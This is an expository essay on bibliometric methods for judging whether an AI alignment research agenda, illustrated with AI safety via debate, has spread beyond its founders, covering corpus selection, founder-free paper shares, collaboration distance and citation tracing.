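# Measuring whether an AI alignment agenda has spread beyond its founders

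## What it means for an agenda to spread, and what publication records can show

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an analysis of the field's literature, defines the aim more broadly as ensuring that AI benefits humans. Training can give a system behaviors its developers didn't intend, and people may be unable to check the work of a system more capable than they are. No general solution exists, so researchers pursue many partial ones. Each of these lines of work is an agenda, and it usually begins with one person or a small group.

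A funder deciding whether to renew support for an agenda, or a student about to start a doctorate on it, would like to know whether anyone besides its founders finds the work worth doing. Publication records can partly answer this with little effort, because they show who wrote what, with whom, where, and which earlier work they cited.

### Agendas, founders and where they publish

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual catalogue by the group Arb Research, arranges about 800 papers and posts under some 70 agendas. Its compilers explain in their *Methodology* that work can be grouped because of similar methods, similar aims, "or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The last criterion hides spread, because an agenda defined by who works with its leader will never appear to leave the leader's circle, even if outsiders take up its methods or aims. The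 compilers call their 2025 list "less charisma-based" than its predecessor, which makes it a safer starting point for measuring spread.

For measuring spread, an agenda is a research programme with a shared problem, a proposed approach and an identifiable first statement. This definition is narrower than the catalogue's, which includes some programmes with no leader. One is "iterative alignment", the routine tuning of models' output by company teams, which the compilers call "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". Nobody can ask whether a leaderless programme would continue without its founders. Debate fits the narrower definition. It addresses the problem of how people can trust the work of an AI system that they cannot fully check. Two systems argue against each other, on the premise that true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano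 and Dario Amodei set out the proposal in a 2018 paper.

A founder is anyone who wrote the paper or post that first set out the agenda, unless the person counting states a wider definition. Two people who apply this narrow rule will get the same names, but it leaves out anyone who shaped the idea in conversation or joined a few months later. Counting those people as outsiders makes the agenda look more independent of its founders than it is.

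Work on many agendas is split between papers and forum posts, so a search of only one would miss part of it. The main forum, the AI Alignment Forum, opened under that name in October 2018 as a place for leading researchers to discuss ideas and for new ones to join in, according to its entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. Speed is a large part of the appeal. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research says even the fastest conferences take about three months, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Researchers outside academia gave David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, another reason, which bears more directly on spread: everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. The organisers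 of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue, complain, however, that feedback on forums is uneven and often lacks expert review.

### Degrees of independent uptake

Independent uptake means that people outside the founders' circle use, test, extend or refute the agenda's ideas in their own work. One can rank it by how much of their own effort and judgement they put in.

The lowest level is mention, where a paper on some other method lists debate among the alternatives in a single line. Strictly, this falls short of uptake, but a raw citation count does not distinguish it from use. The next level is application, where a team runs debates between models to catch errors in, say, medical summaries, without changing the method. In an extension, the team alters the method, perhaps to handle questions on which neither debater knows the answer. Replication and refutation rank higher still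 because they test the founders' results, which a team extending the method can take on trust. The team repeats the experiment or looks for cases in which the dishonest debater wins. The highest level is a new line of work, in which outsiders pose questions the founders never asked and other people go on to answer them. This order is a convention, and it fails in some cases, since a careless replication takes less thought than a good extension.

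Refutations by outsiders count as evidence that an agenda has spread, because the outsiders understood it well enough to find its weak point and judged it worth months of work. *Innovation adoption* (Zhai, Ding and Zhang, 2021) lists opponents alongside supporters among the people whose efforts carry an innovation forward. The editors of the Alignment Journal include "refutations of published results" among the work they would like to see more of. Refutations still need a separate count, since a burst of them followed by silence would mean that the agenda had reached outsiders and gone no further. A count of zero would be weak evidence of anything, because the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* found technical critiques somewhat rare across the whole field and rated its own coverage of them as poor.

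Spread is also not evidence of truth. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018) treats an idea's quality as its chance of passing between two connected institutions, and examines how quality trades off against where the idea starts. In the hiring network of computer science departments, prestigious universities are closer on average to the others, so an idea that starts at one of them has fewer steps to travel. Money and fashion can also help an idea spread. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, "misguided", and has attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and of grantmakers. Hendrycks may be wrong about that agenda, but the number of people working on it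 can't settle whether he is. A sound but difficult idea may also go unadopted for years.

### Two hypotheses

An agenda that has produced papers steadily for several years might still depend on its founders and their circle, and fade if they turned to something else (the founder-dependence hypothesis), or it might continue without them (the self-sustaining hypothesis). The number of papers is not enough to distinguish these, because a busy founder with enough students can produce almost any total. The evidence has to come from who the authors are, where they work and what they cite.

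If an agenda depends on its founders, new authors should arrive by writing with a founder or a founder's coauthor, and few should go on to bring in others. A self-sustaining agenda should also attract authors without those ties, some of whom publish on it more than once and recruit their own collaborators. Zhai and colleagues measured both routes for seven well-known algorithms, including LDA, a method for finding the topics in a body of text. They traced each author who cited an algorithm, or a paper that cited it, to the coauthor who had done so earliest. Authors with no earlier coauthor counted as having adopted the algorithm directly, from reading or lectures. The two routes were similarly effective at spreading the algorithms, with direct adoption ahead in the early years.

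Zhai and colleagues' figures also show that an algorithm's spread from coauthor to coauthor dwindles unless readers elsewhere keep starting new chains. At each step away from the source, at most about 10 percent of adopters passed the algorithm on, to about five coauthors each, so each step reached no more than about half as many people as the last. These algorithms were exceptionally successful, though, and Zhai and colleagues counted every citation as an adoption, so the proportions may not apply to a young alignment agenda.

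The two kinds of agenda should also differ in where their papers come from. Most papers on a founder-dependent agenda come from the founders' own institution, and new institutions appear when a student or colleague moves. A self-sustaining agenda has papers from institutions that never employed a founder, and it would survive any single closure or lost grant. *Tracing scientific influence* (2010), which follows citations to a paper by the sociologist Robert Merton, names two ways that ideas spread, through researchers who carry them to new places and through new journals, which are a sign that a new community is forming. A group started elsewhere by a former student is at first a branch of the founders' circle, and becomes evidence of independence later, when people there publish without ties to the founders.

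The pattern of citations matters more than their number. If an agenda depends on its founders, later papers cite the founding paper but seldom one another, so a citation graph looks like a star. If the agenda is self-sustaining, outsiders also build on and dispute one another's results, and some come to rely on those results more than on the founding paper.

Both hypotheses concern what would happen if the founders left, and a record of what did happen gives only indirect evidence about that. One way to simulate their departure is to delete the central people from the data and look at what remains. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) reports such a test on the coauthorship network of 6,442 conference papers about AI safety and AI ethics. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest coauthorship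 paths between the two fields. After Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, that figure was zero, which they took as a sign of extreme fragility. But it was also zero in both kinds of randomised network they built for comparison, so the collapse alone is not evidence of anything special about how these two fields connect. Deleting founders from the data also leaves in place their influence on everyone who read the first paper.

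### A ten-paper example

A small invented agenda illustrates these patterns. Single letters stand for authors, and Lab, North, South, East and West are institutions. A and B are the founders because they wrote the agenda's first statement, P1.

| Paper | Year | Authors and institutions | Cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | A, B (Lab) | none |
| P2 | 1 | A, B, C (Lab) | P1 |
| P3 | 2 | B, C (Lab) | P1 |
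| P4 | 2 | C (Lab), D (North) | P1 |
| P5 | 2 | A (Lab), E (South) | P1 |
| P6 | 3 | D, F (North) | P1, P4 |
| P7 | 3 | E, G (South) | P1, P5 |
| P8 | 3 | H, I (East) | P1 |
| P9 | 4 | H, J (East) | P1, P8 |
| P10 | 4 | K, M (West) | P1 |

For two years every paper has an author at Lab. D and E then return to North and South and continue the work there, publishing with new partners. Either hypothesis could explain this. The East papers are harder to reconcile with founder-dependence, because H appears in year 3 with no visible tie to Lab, then publishes again a year later with a different coauthor, building on the earlier East paper. C is hard to classify because the narrow definition makes C an outsider, even though C was writing with both founders at the same institution in the agenda's first year.

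### What the two networks record

A coauthorship network is a graph with authors as its nodes and a link between any two who have written a paper together. The example has twelve authors and ten links, and the authors form three separate groups, which are A to G, H to J, and K and M. A citation network has papers as its nodes and an arrow from each paper to every paper it cites. The example has ten papers and twelve arrows, nine of which point to P1, and all the papers form one connected group. K and M have no coauthorship connection to the founders, but their work cites the founding paper directly.

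Coauthorship is good evidence of contact, since people who write a paper together have usually exchanged ideas at length. Roytburg and Miller preferred it to citations for this reason, and because citations are a noisy sign of how readers received a work. They grant that coauthorship misses influence without collaboration, which is the form independent uptake often takes. Citations can show influence between people who have never met, but they can also be made out of courtesy.

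How the data are cleaned also affects the results. Roytburg and Miller dropped every author with only one paper in their collection, leaving 4,564 of 20,690 authors, because the network was otherwise too sparse to analyse. They note that the result represents newcomers less well. In the ten-paper example, the same rule would remove six of the twelve authors, including K and M, so West would no longer appear in the data.

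Neither network captures conversation. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) notes that ideas also travel at meetings and by word of mouth, sometimes without formal publication. These informal channels are unusually dense in alignment research, where Transformer describes funders and researchers living and working in the same handful of buildings in a few cities. H might have spent a summer at Lab or received A's comments on a draft of P8, and the table would look the same. Such gaps make an agenda seem more independent than it is.

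Publication records can also understate an agenda's spread, because they miss unpublished work. An agenda that looks abandoned from outside could be in daily use inside a company. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) note in *AI safety* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, had decided to keep most of its work unpublished for security reasons. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, and a former OpenAI employee recalls a review process so heavy that it affected which projects people were willing to start.

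Researchers can also use a technique without citing the work that introduced it. Zhai and colleagues traced the spread of the support vector machine, a standard method for classifying data, through a 1998 tutorial because later researchers tended to cite it instead of the original 1992 paper. Once a technique is routine, its users may cite nothing, or write no paper. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on iterative alignment and lists 18 outputs for it, compared with 44 for sparse coding, a single technique within interpretability.

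## Deciding which papers belong to the agenda

Every measure of spread starts from a corpus, the set of papers and posts someone has counted as part of the agenda. Changing the corpus changes the share of papers with no founder among their authors, the list of institutions and the coauthorship network. Errors in the corpus are hard to notice later because the measures can be calculated just as easily from the wrong papers.

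*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared four methods of identifying AI research in the same 72 million publications. Together the methods selected about five million papers, but only about 595,000 were selected by all four. The share of selected papers with an author at a Chinese institution ranged from 35 to 44 percent depending on the method, so the choice of method would also have changed a count of institutions. AI research is also easier to identify than work on an alignment agenda, because AI has its own conferences and its own categories on the preprint server arXiv.

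### Ways to build a corpus

A keyword search collects every paper whose title or abstract contains the agenda's vocabulary. It is easy for anyone to run and repeat. But a search using CSET's hand-compiled list of 104 English and 35 Chinese terms found only half of the papers from leading AI conferences. Vocabulary changes over the years, and technical abstracts often use terms too obscure to be included in such a list. Adding common words recovers some of the missing papers but also brings in many irrelevant ones.

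Counting every paper that cites the founding paper as part of the agenda avoids the problem of vocabulary. Molontay and Nagy (2019), in *Two Decades of Network Science*, did this with three famous papers on networks. They counted any paper that cited at least one of the three as network science and its authors as network scientists, which gave them 29,528 papers and 52,406 people. They call these definitions "quite arbitrary", since some network science cites none of the three and some of the citing papers are about other subjects. For example, the person with the most coauthors in their network is a neuroscientist with 444, of whom 387 come from a single brain-imaging paper. Because that paper cites at least one of the three, all 388 of its authors were counted as network scientists.

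Selecting only papers that cite the founding paper also biases the measurement of spread. Every paper in the corpus links to the founding paper, so the citation graph will look at least partly like the star expected of a founder-dependent agenda. The corpus also omits papers by outsiders who learned the idea from a later paper and cite only that one.

Reading the candidates removes most of the passing mentions. To study what alignment researchers mean by human values, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, collected 576 papers that cite four influential seed papers. They kept 94, discarding those that used the term "value alignment" only in passing. The choice of seeds probably shaped what they found. Three of the four have human preferences or human feedback in the title, which makes it less surprising that 82 percent of the sample used preferences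 as a stand-in for values. The team also ranked the candidates by citation count. When such a ranking decides what gets read, the newest papers by outsiders tend to be left out because they have had no time to collect citations. Reading is also slow. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) combined a database search with nine seed papers, then rejected 1,701 of the 1,778 candidates left after removing duplicates and the like.

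Expert lists rely on people who know the field. They can recognise a relevant paper whatever its wording, but nobody has read everything. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, under stated criteria. Although the search covered only three companies, a reader of the forum LessWrong said it had missed some of DeepMind's interpretability papers. Experts on an agenda are likely to know its founders' circle best, so their omissions probably make the agenda look more dependent on its founders than it is.

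Citation clusters group papers by how densely they cite one another, whatever words they use. CSET had already sorted much of the scientific literature into such clusters. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched them for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness research aims to make systems hold up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, and reward learning has a system infer its goal from people instead of being given one. Toner and Acharya used keywords to find 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained a safety term and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then judged a random sample from each remaining cluster and dropped any in which less than 40 percent of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

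This method finds papers that use unexpected terms, but it includes every paper in a cluster, relevant or not. Toner and Acharya estimate that the relevant share ranges from 62 percent, in a cluster on people training robots, to 96 percent, in one on inputs designed to fool a model. Weighted by cluster size, their estimates imply that about one paper in six did not belong. Their appendix gives lower figures than the main text for two clusters, in one case 56 percent instead of 81, and using those figures would raise the irrelevant share to nearly one in five. Clusters are also too large to isolate a small agenda. The smallest of the eight had 435 papers, so an agenda with fifty would be only a small part of one. Clusters also change as new papers arrive. CSET had redrawn its map before the brief came out, and the new map had only near equivalents of the original eight.

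A classifier can work from meaning instead of exact words. It represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The simplest version accepts a paper if its embedding is close to that of a description of the field. In Schoeberl and colleagues' comparison, a system like this used descriptions drawn from Wikipedia and the sources it cites, and found 44 percent of the conference papers, fewer than the keywords did. Citation clusters found 76 percent. A model trained on papers that arXiv's volunteer editors had labelled found 81 percent, though its training data included many of the same conference papers.

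Few agendas have enough labelled papers to train a classifier. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) had to create labels even for AI safety as a whole. Its staff annotated articles over several rounds and refined the definition as they went. For a young agenda, most examples would be the founders' own papers, and a classifier trained on those may reject papers by outsiders who write differently.

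A language model can apply a written inclusion rule without such training. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 conference papers this way, because a word such as "alignment" can refer to matching up two images as well as to human values. A first pass, with instructions to keep doubtful cases, selected 3,172 papers as AI safety, and a second pass with longer instructions confirmed 2,182 of them. The result still depends on the rule. Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, around highly capable systems, so their set of papers was narrower than that of Roytburg and Miller, whose keyword search and language-model filter also included work on robustness and explainability.

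### Two literatures called "debate"

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a contest in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The purpose is to train systems on questions too hard for the judge to answer alone. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument instead of checking every fact about both places. A system loses if it changes its answer partway through, for example to Hawaii.

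Du and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, use "debate" for a different procedure. Several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a number of rounds. The procedure has no judge, and a copy that changes its answer is working as intended. The aim is to get more accurate answers, not to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) follows the same framework and takes a majority vote at the end.

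A keyword search for "debate" returns both kinds of paper. The accuracy literature is large enough to have its own survey, *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025). Adding "alignment" to the search doesn't separate them, because *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) has both words in its title but is about accuracy on cultural questions.

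Citations don't separate them either. Du and colleagues cite Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper as the most similar earlier work. *ART* (2026), a paper on checking factual claims, credits Irving and colleagues with the idea of AI debate and lists Du and colleagues' method among its recent implementations. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) cites both as background to a recommender system, so it would be included if every paper citing Irving and colleagues were counted as debate research.

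The opposite error is to miss papers by outsiders who take up an idea and rename it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step, and a judge checks the consensus they reach. This did better than debate with the weakest judges, by 6.3 percent on average, but worse with stronger ones. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a single model argues for its answer, which the person accepts only if it passes a series of checks. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists other related protocols, including market-making and self-critique. Many of these are separate proposals, and counting them all as debate would stretch the agenda a long way. But someone who searches titles only for "debate" would miss the first two papers and couldn't consider whether to include them.

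A written rule settles most such cases. A narrow rule might admit a paper only if AI systems argue against each other before a less capable judge, to help that judge supervise them. A wide rule might admit any method in which a less capable judge assesses the arguments of more capable systems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) easily meets the narrow rule. The researchers, none of whom is a founder of the agenda, had a strong model argue both sides of scientific questions before non-experts, whose accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent.

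*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is closer to the agenda's boundary. One model proposes an answer and another criticises it before a weaker judge, but removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If a follow-up paper kept only the answer, one critique and the judgement, a reviewer would have to decide whether a single critique counts as debate.

| Work | How the answer is settled | "Debate" in title | Narrow rule | Wide rule |
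|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Less capable judge chooses between opponents | yes | in | in |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Less capable judge hears an answer and its critic | yes | in | in |
| *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* | Judge checks a consensus | no | out | in |
| *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* | Person checks one model's claims | no | out | in |
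| Du and colleagues | Copies revise towards agreement | yes | out | out |
| *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* | Larger model settles remaining disagreements | yes | out | out |

The last row shows why the rule has to specify the judge's ability. That paper's judge is a larger model than the debaters, so a rule that required only a judge would include the paper.

### How a wrong corpus shifts the founder-free share

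The founder-free share is the fraction of the corpus that has no founder among its authors. Stray papers push it up, because a paper on an unrelated subject is unlikely to have a founder among its authors. Let *s* be the observed share, *p* the true share and *c* the fraction of the corpus that does not belong. If all the strays are founder-free, as well as a fraction *p* of the remaining papers, then

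*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*, and so *p* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

In the ten-paper example, six papers have neither A nor B as an author, so the measured share is 60 percent. If the two East papers, P8 and P9, turn out to be about multi-agent debate, then *c* is 20 percent and the true share is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8, or 50 percent, which is four of the eight remaining papers. The correction also removes the two papers that were the strongest evidence against founder-dependence.

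The overstatement, *s* − *p*, equals *c*(1 − *p*), so it is largest for the agendas that depend most on their founders. With the same 20 percent of strays, an agenda that no outsider had worked on would show a founder-free share of 20 percent. The formula does not cover strays written by founders, such as their papers on other subjects, which lower the share.

Statisticians use a more general version, the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, to correct a measured rate for both false positives and false negatives. The formula above is the case with no false negatives. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied the adjustment to the results of a detector of machine-written text. The detector had flagged 13.1 percent of computer science review papers from 2020 to 2022, when the true figure should have been close to zero, so they used that error rate to correct later estimates.

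Researchers can estimate *c* for a corpus by reading a random sample of its papers. Toner and Acharya chose sample sizes that would put their estimates within about ten percentage points of the true value. That margin is still imprecise. If *c* could be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent, an observed share of 60 percent could mean a true share anywhere from 43 to 56 percent.

Missing outsiders' papers lowers the observed share. If a search finds every paper with a founder but only a fraction *r* of the others, a true share of *p* is observed as *rp*/(*rp* + 1 − *p*). Suppose the East papers do belong to the agenda, but the search misses them because they use another name for the idea. Then *r* is two-thirds, and the observed share is 50 percent instead of the true 60. Errors can also cancel. If the search misses both East papers but includes two outsiders' papers that don't belong, the observed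 share is the correct 60 percent, but some of the authors and institutions counted are wrong. One can estimate *r* by checking what fraction of a list compiled by other means the search finds, as Schoeberl and colleagues did with the conference papers.

### Databases and author names

Even a good rule can only select papers that the database contains. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research in all fields, assigns identifiers to authors and institutions and lets anyone download the whole collection. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which takes its papers from OpenAlex, notes that specialised databases, such as dblp for computing, index their own fields more thoroughly. Semantic Scholar is also free and can supply a list of citing papers automatically, which is how Smart and colleagues collected theirs. Google Scholar covers more theses, reports and papers on personal websites, but it offers no official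 bulk access, and Smart and colleagues found that even looking up citation counts was slow.

Papers on an alignment agenda often appear on arXiv before anywhere else. *On the Carbon Footprint of Economic Research* (2026) uses arXiv because, it argues, peer-reviewed outlets alone would under-represent current work in a fast-moving field. But author affiliations are harder to find for arXiv papers. Schoeberl and colleagues found an affiliation for at least one author on 72 percent of them, compared with 98 percent of papers from leading conferences.

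On October 31, 2025, arXiv announced that it would stop accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science. Elazar and Antoniak classify about half the papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category as review or position papers, compared with 2.4 percent in computer vision. A drop in an agenda's conceptual papers on arXiv after that date may therefore reflect the new policy rather than a loss of interest.

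Combining databases fills some gaps but creates duplicates, because a preprint and its conference version can have separate records. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes merging records when enough of six details match, including the title, abstract, author names and year.

Author names also cause errors. Molontay and Nagy found the same person in the Web of Science database under several versions of one name, with initials or without, and built a dictionary to match them. They could not separate different people who shared a name, a problem they describe as mainly affecting Asian authors, and judged the resulting error negligible. That may be true in a network of 52,406 people, but a single mistake matters much more for an agenda with two founders, A and B. If a database lists B as two people, papers under the second name will appear to have no founder unless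 A is also an author. If it merges B with a stranger of the same name, the stranger's papers will be counted as B's, and the stranger's coauthors will appear to have worked with B.

Forum pseudonyms have the same effect as a split name. A founder who posts under an invented name looks like an outsider, and a researcher who posts under one name and publishes under another counts as two people. Because there are so few founders, the best remedy is to check each founder's name variants and known pseudonyms by hand. If nobody has publicly connected a pseudonym to a person, the author's independence is unknown.

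### A procedure

Whoever counts the papers should write the inclusion rule before computing any result, and should define the agenda by what a paper does, since the name alone is unreliable. They should then gather candidates by at least two methods with different weaknesses, such as a keyword search with several synonyms and a search for papers that cite the founding paper or its best-known successors. The searches should be broad enough to return some irrelevant papers, which a reader can reject later, because a paper that the searches miss will never be considered.

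Two people should then apply the rule separately, with authors and institutions hidden, since someone who recognises a founder's name may be readier to accept a borderline paper. They should report how often they agreed before discussing their differences. Raw agreement can flatter them. If each accepts 90 percent of the candidates, they will agree on 82 percent by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most there could have been:

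κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement of 91 percent would then give a kappa of only 0.5. Elazar and Antoniak reached a kappa of 0.85 when labelling 200 papers as reviews or not. When Silva and Oduro compared two language models on whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper, the models agreed 85 percent of the time, but their kappa was 0.46. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of about 85 percent, yet the figures they list for their fifteen questions average about 70 percent, with kappas from 0.03 to 0.54. Those questions concerned the content of papers already in the sample, such as whether a paper treats values as measurable. The results show how much two careful readers can differ when a rule leaves room for interpretation.

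Once the two readers agree well, a language model can apply their rule to a larger set, provided they test the model on papers it has not seen. They should then compute every measure on both a narrow corpus and a wide one, and publish a list of the papers that appear in only one of them. If the founder-free share is 55 percent on the narrow corpus and 60 percent on the wide one, the borderline papers hardly matter. A gap between 25 and 60 percent would mean that the answer depends on what counts as the agenda. The wide figure will often be higher, because a wide rule admits related proposals that have founders of their own.

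## Papers without the founders, their coauthors or anyone connected to them

Once the corpus is settled, calculating the founder-free share only requires counting papers. In the ten-paper example, the share is 6 of 10 overall, and 0 of 2, 1 of 3, 3 of 3 and 2 of 2 by year. On these figures alone, the founders seem to have handed the agenda over to others within two years.

The share depends on who counts as a founder. Counting C as a third founder also excludes P4, which lowers the share to 5 out of 10. When it is unclear whether an early collaborator counts as a founder, it is best to report both figures.

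Ten papers are also too few for a precise estimate. If the corpus is complete, six of its papers lack a founder and there is no doubt about the count. The doubt concerns the tendency behind it, or how often papers on this agenda would appear without a founder if its history could run again. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion in a small sample, is

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

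where *s* is the observed share, *n* is the number of papers and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With *s* = 0.6 and *n* = 10, it runs from about 31 to 83 percent. The formula in most introductory textbooks, *s* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), breaks down when the share is 0 or 1. It would attach no uncertainty at all to the 3 out of 3 in year 3, for which the Wilson interval runs from 44 to 100 percent.

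Even the Wilson interval is too narrow here, because it treats the papers as independent. H wrote both P8 and P9, and once H had worked on the agenda without a founder, a second founder-free paper was likely. If the ten papers held only as much information as five independent ones, the interval around the same 60 percent share would be 23 to 88 percent. A simple safeguard is to report the number of separate teams alongside the share. The six founder-free papers come from four teams, since D worked on both P4 and P6, and H on both P8 and P9.

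### Why the share rises in a growing field

Founders can write only so many papers a year, so the share of papers without a founder as an author rises in almost any field that grows. Suppose an agenda's founders write four papers every year while the yearly total grows from 8 to 40. The share without a founder would rise from 50 to 90 percent, even if every new author were a former student of the founders.

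The share of founder-free papers also rises when the founders stop publishing. A and B published nothing in year 4, so that year's share was 100 percent, even though the number of founder-free papers had fallen from three to two. A single paper would have produced the same percentage, so a yearly share can mislead unless the number of papers is given with it.

Whether 60 percent is high depends on the shares for other agendas of similar age and size. If five of them had shares between 50 and 70 percent four years after their first statements, 60 percent would be ordinary, but it would suggest unusually wide uptake if their shares were between 20 and 30 percent. The comparison should measure each agenda at the same age, because older agendas have had longer to attract outsiders. It should also account for the number of founders, because an agenda announced in a paper with eight authors has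 eight people whose later work lowers the share, rather than one.

### Collaboration distance

P4 has no founder among its authors, but C wrote it soon after writing two papers with the founders. A stricter test also excludes people close to the founders. An author's collaboration distance is the smallest number of coauthorship links between that author and a founder, and a paper's distance is that of its closest author. In the example, C and E are at distance 1, D and G at distance 2, and F at distance 3. No chain of papers links H, I, J, K or M to a founder.

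| Whose papers to exclude | Papers left | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | P4, P6, P7, P8, P9, P10 | 6 of 10 |
| Founders and their direct coauthors | P6, P8, P9, P10 | 4 of 10 |
| Everyone connected to a founder | P8, P9, P10 | 3 of 10 |

The number of papers that count as independent falls by half from the top row to the bottom row. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 10 runs from 11 to 60 percent, so in a corpus this small, chance matters about as much as the choice of rule.

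Finding direct coauthors requires searching the authors' whole publication records, because H might have written with A on another subject. Only links that already existed when a paper appeared should count against its independence. Otherwise, if H and A wrote something together in year 5, H's papers from years 3 and 4 would no longer count as independent.

The rule in the bottom row of the table, which excludes everyone connected to a founder, is useful only within the agenda's own corpus, because almost everybody is connected in a complete publication record. Zhai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the average distance between authors in computing had settled at about six links. A chain that long is no evidence that the first person influenced the last. On full publication records, it is more sensible to exclude only people within one or two links of a founder.

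Unconnected authors also become scarcer as a field matures. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that in computer vision, machine learning and language processing, researchers at the edges of the coauthorship network gradually formed links with its core. So as an agenda grows, the share of papers with no connection to a founder may fall even while the share without a founder as an author rises. Comparing agendas of the same age makes both shares easier to interpret.

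Coauthorship distance can make a founder's students look either too close to the founder or too independent. A student whose laboratory head is a coauthor on every paper stays at distance 1 permanently, even if the two disagree about everything ten years later. But supervisors in some disciplines seldom coauthor their students' papers, so a student who publishes alone can appear unconnected to the founder. The same can happen with employees if the founder manages their team but doesn't coauthor its papers. Records of where people worked can identify some of these cases.

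Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019), in *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, propose four indicators that can be applied to former students. Two measure whether a researcher has developed a separate collaboration network, and two whether the researcher's themes are separate. The network indicators are more useful for measuring an agenda's spread, because someone who carries on a founder's agenda shares its themes almost by definition and would look dependent on the theme indicators however freely they worked. D and E do fairly well on the network indicators, since each found a new collaborator after working at Lab.

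Very long author lists make distance nearly meaningless. If a founder is one of 300 people who sign a company's report on a new model, the other 299 are all at distance 1, and some of them may never have spoken to the founder. In Molontay and Nagy's network, a brain-imaging paper with 388 authors likewise put each of those neuroscientists at distance 1 from all the others. *Collaboration and topic switches in science* (2023) gives a reason to discount such links. Scientists were more likely to take up a topic the more of their coauthors already worked on it, but the effect was weaker when those coauthors had many other collaborators.

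The simplest remedy is to ignore papers with more than, say, ten authors when measuring distance. Another is to weight each link from a paper with *n* authors by 1/(*n* − 1), so that a link from a two-author paper counts as 1 and a link from the 300-author report counts as about 0.003. Repeated collaboration can also count for more. In Roytburg and Miller's network, two authors are closer the more papers they have written together.

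### Tracing who passed the idea on

Distance shows how close someone is to a founder, but not who learned from whom. F is three links from A and B, but that number doesn't show that F began working on the agenda with D, who had begun with C. An inheritance graph records this sequence. Rotabi, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Kleinberg (2017) developed it in *Tracing the Use of Practices through Networks of Collaboration* to study working habits that people pick up from colleagues.

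Habits are hard to see in a database, so they followed something that travels with them. Scientists who write in LaTeX, a typesetting language, often define macros, which are short names that the program replaces with a longer piece of code. Rotabi and colleagues collected macros from more than a million arXiv papers posted between 1991 and November 2015. They kept those whose code was longer than 20 characters and that at least 30 authors had used. Two people are unlikely to invent the same long string separately, so a second appearance usually means that somebody copied it. For each macro, they built a graph as follows:

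1. Find everyone who used the macro, and the paper in which each person first did so.
2. If an author's first use was in a paper with someone who had used the macro before, draw an arrow from the experienced user to the new one. A newcomer with two experienced coauthors gets two arrows.
3. If nobody on a paper had used the macro before, merge its authors into one starting point, called a source.
4. Follow the arrows forward from each source and count the authors they reach. The source that reaches the most is the seed, even if another source is older.

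For many macros, a large fraction of all users could be traced back to one seed. The chains grew slowly. One macro in a 1994 paper took until 2014 to reach some authors six steps away. A four-year-old agenda will therefore have short chains, which are not evidence that it has failed to spread.

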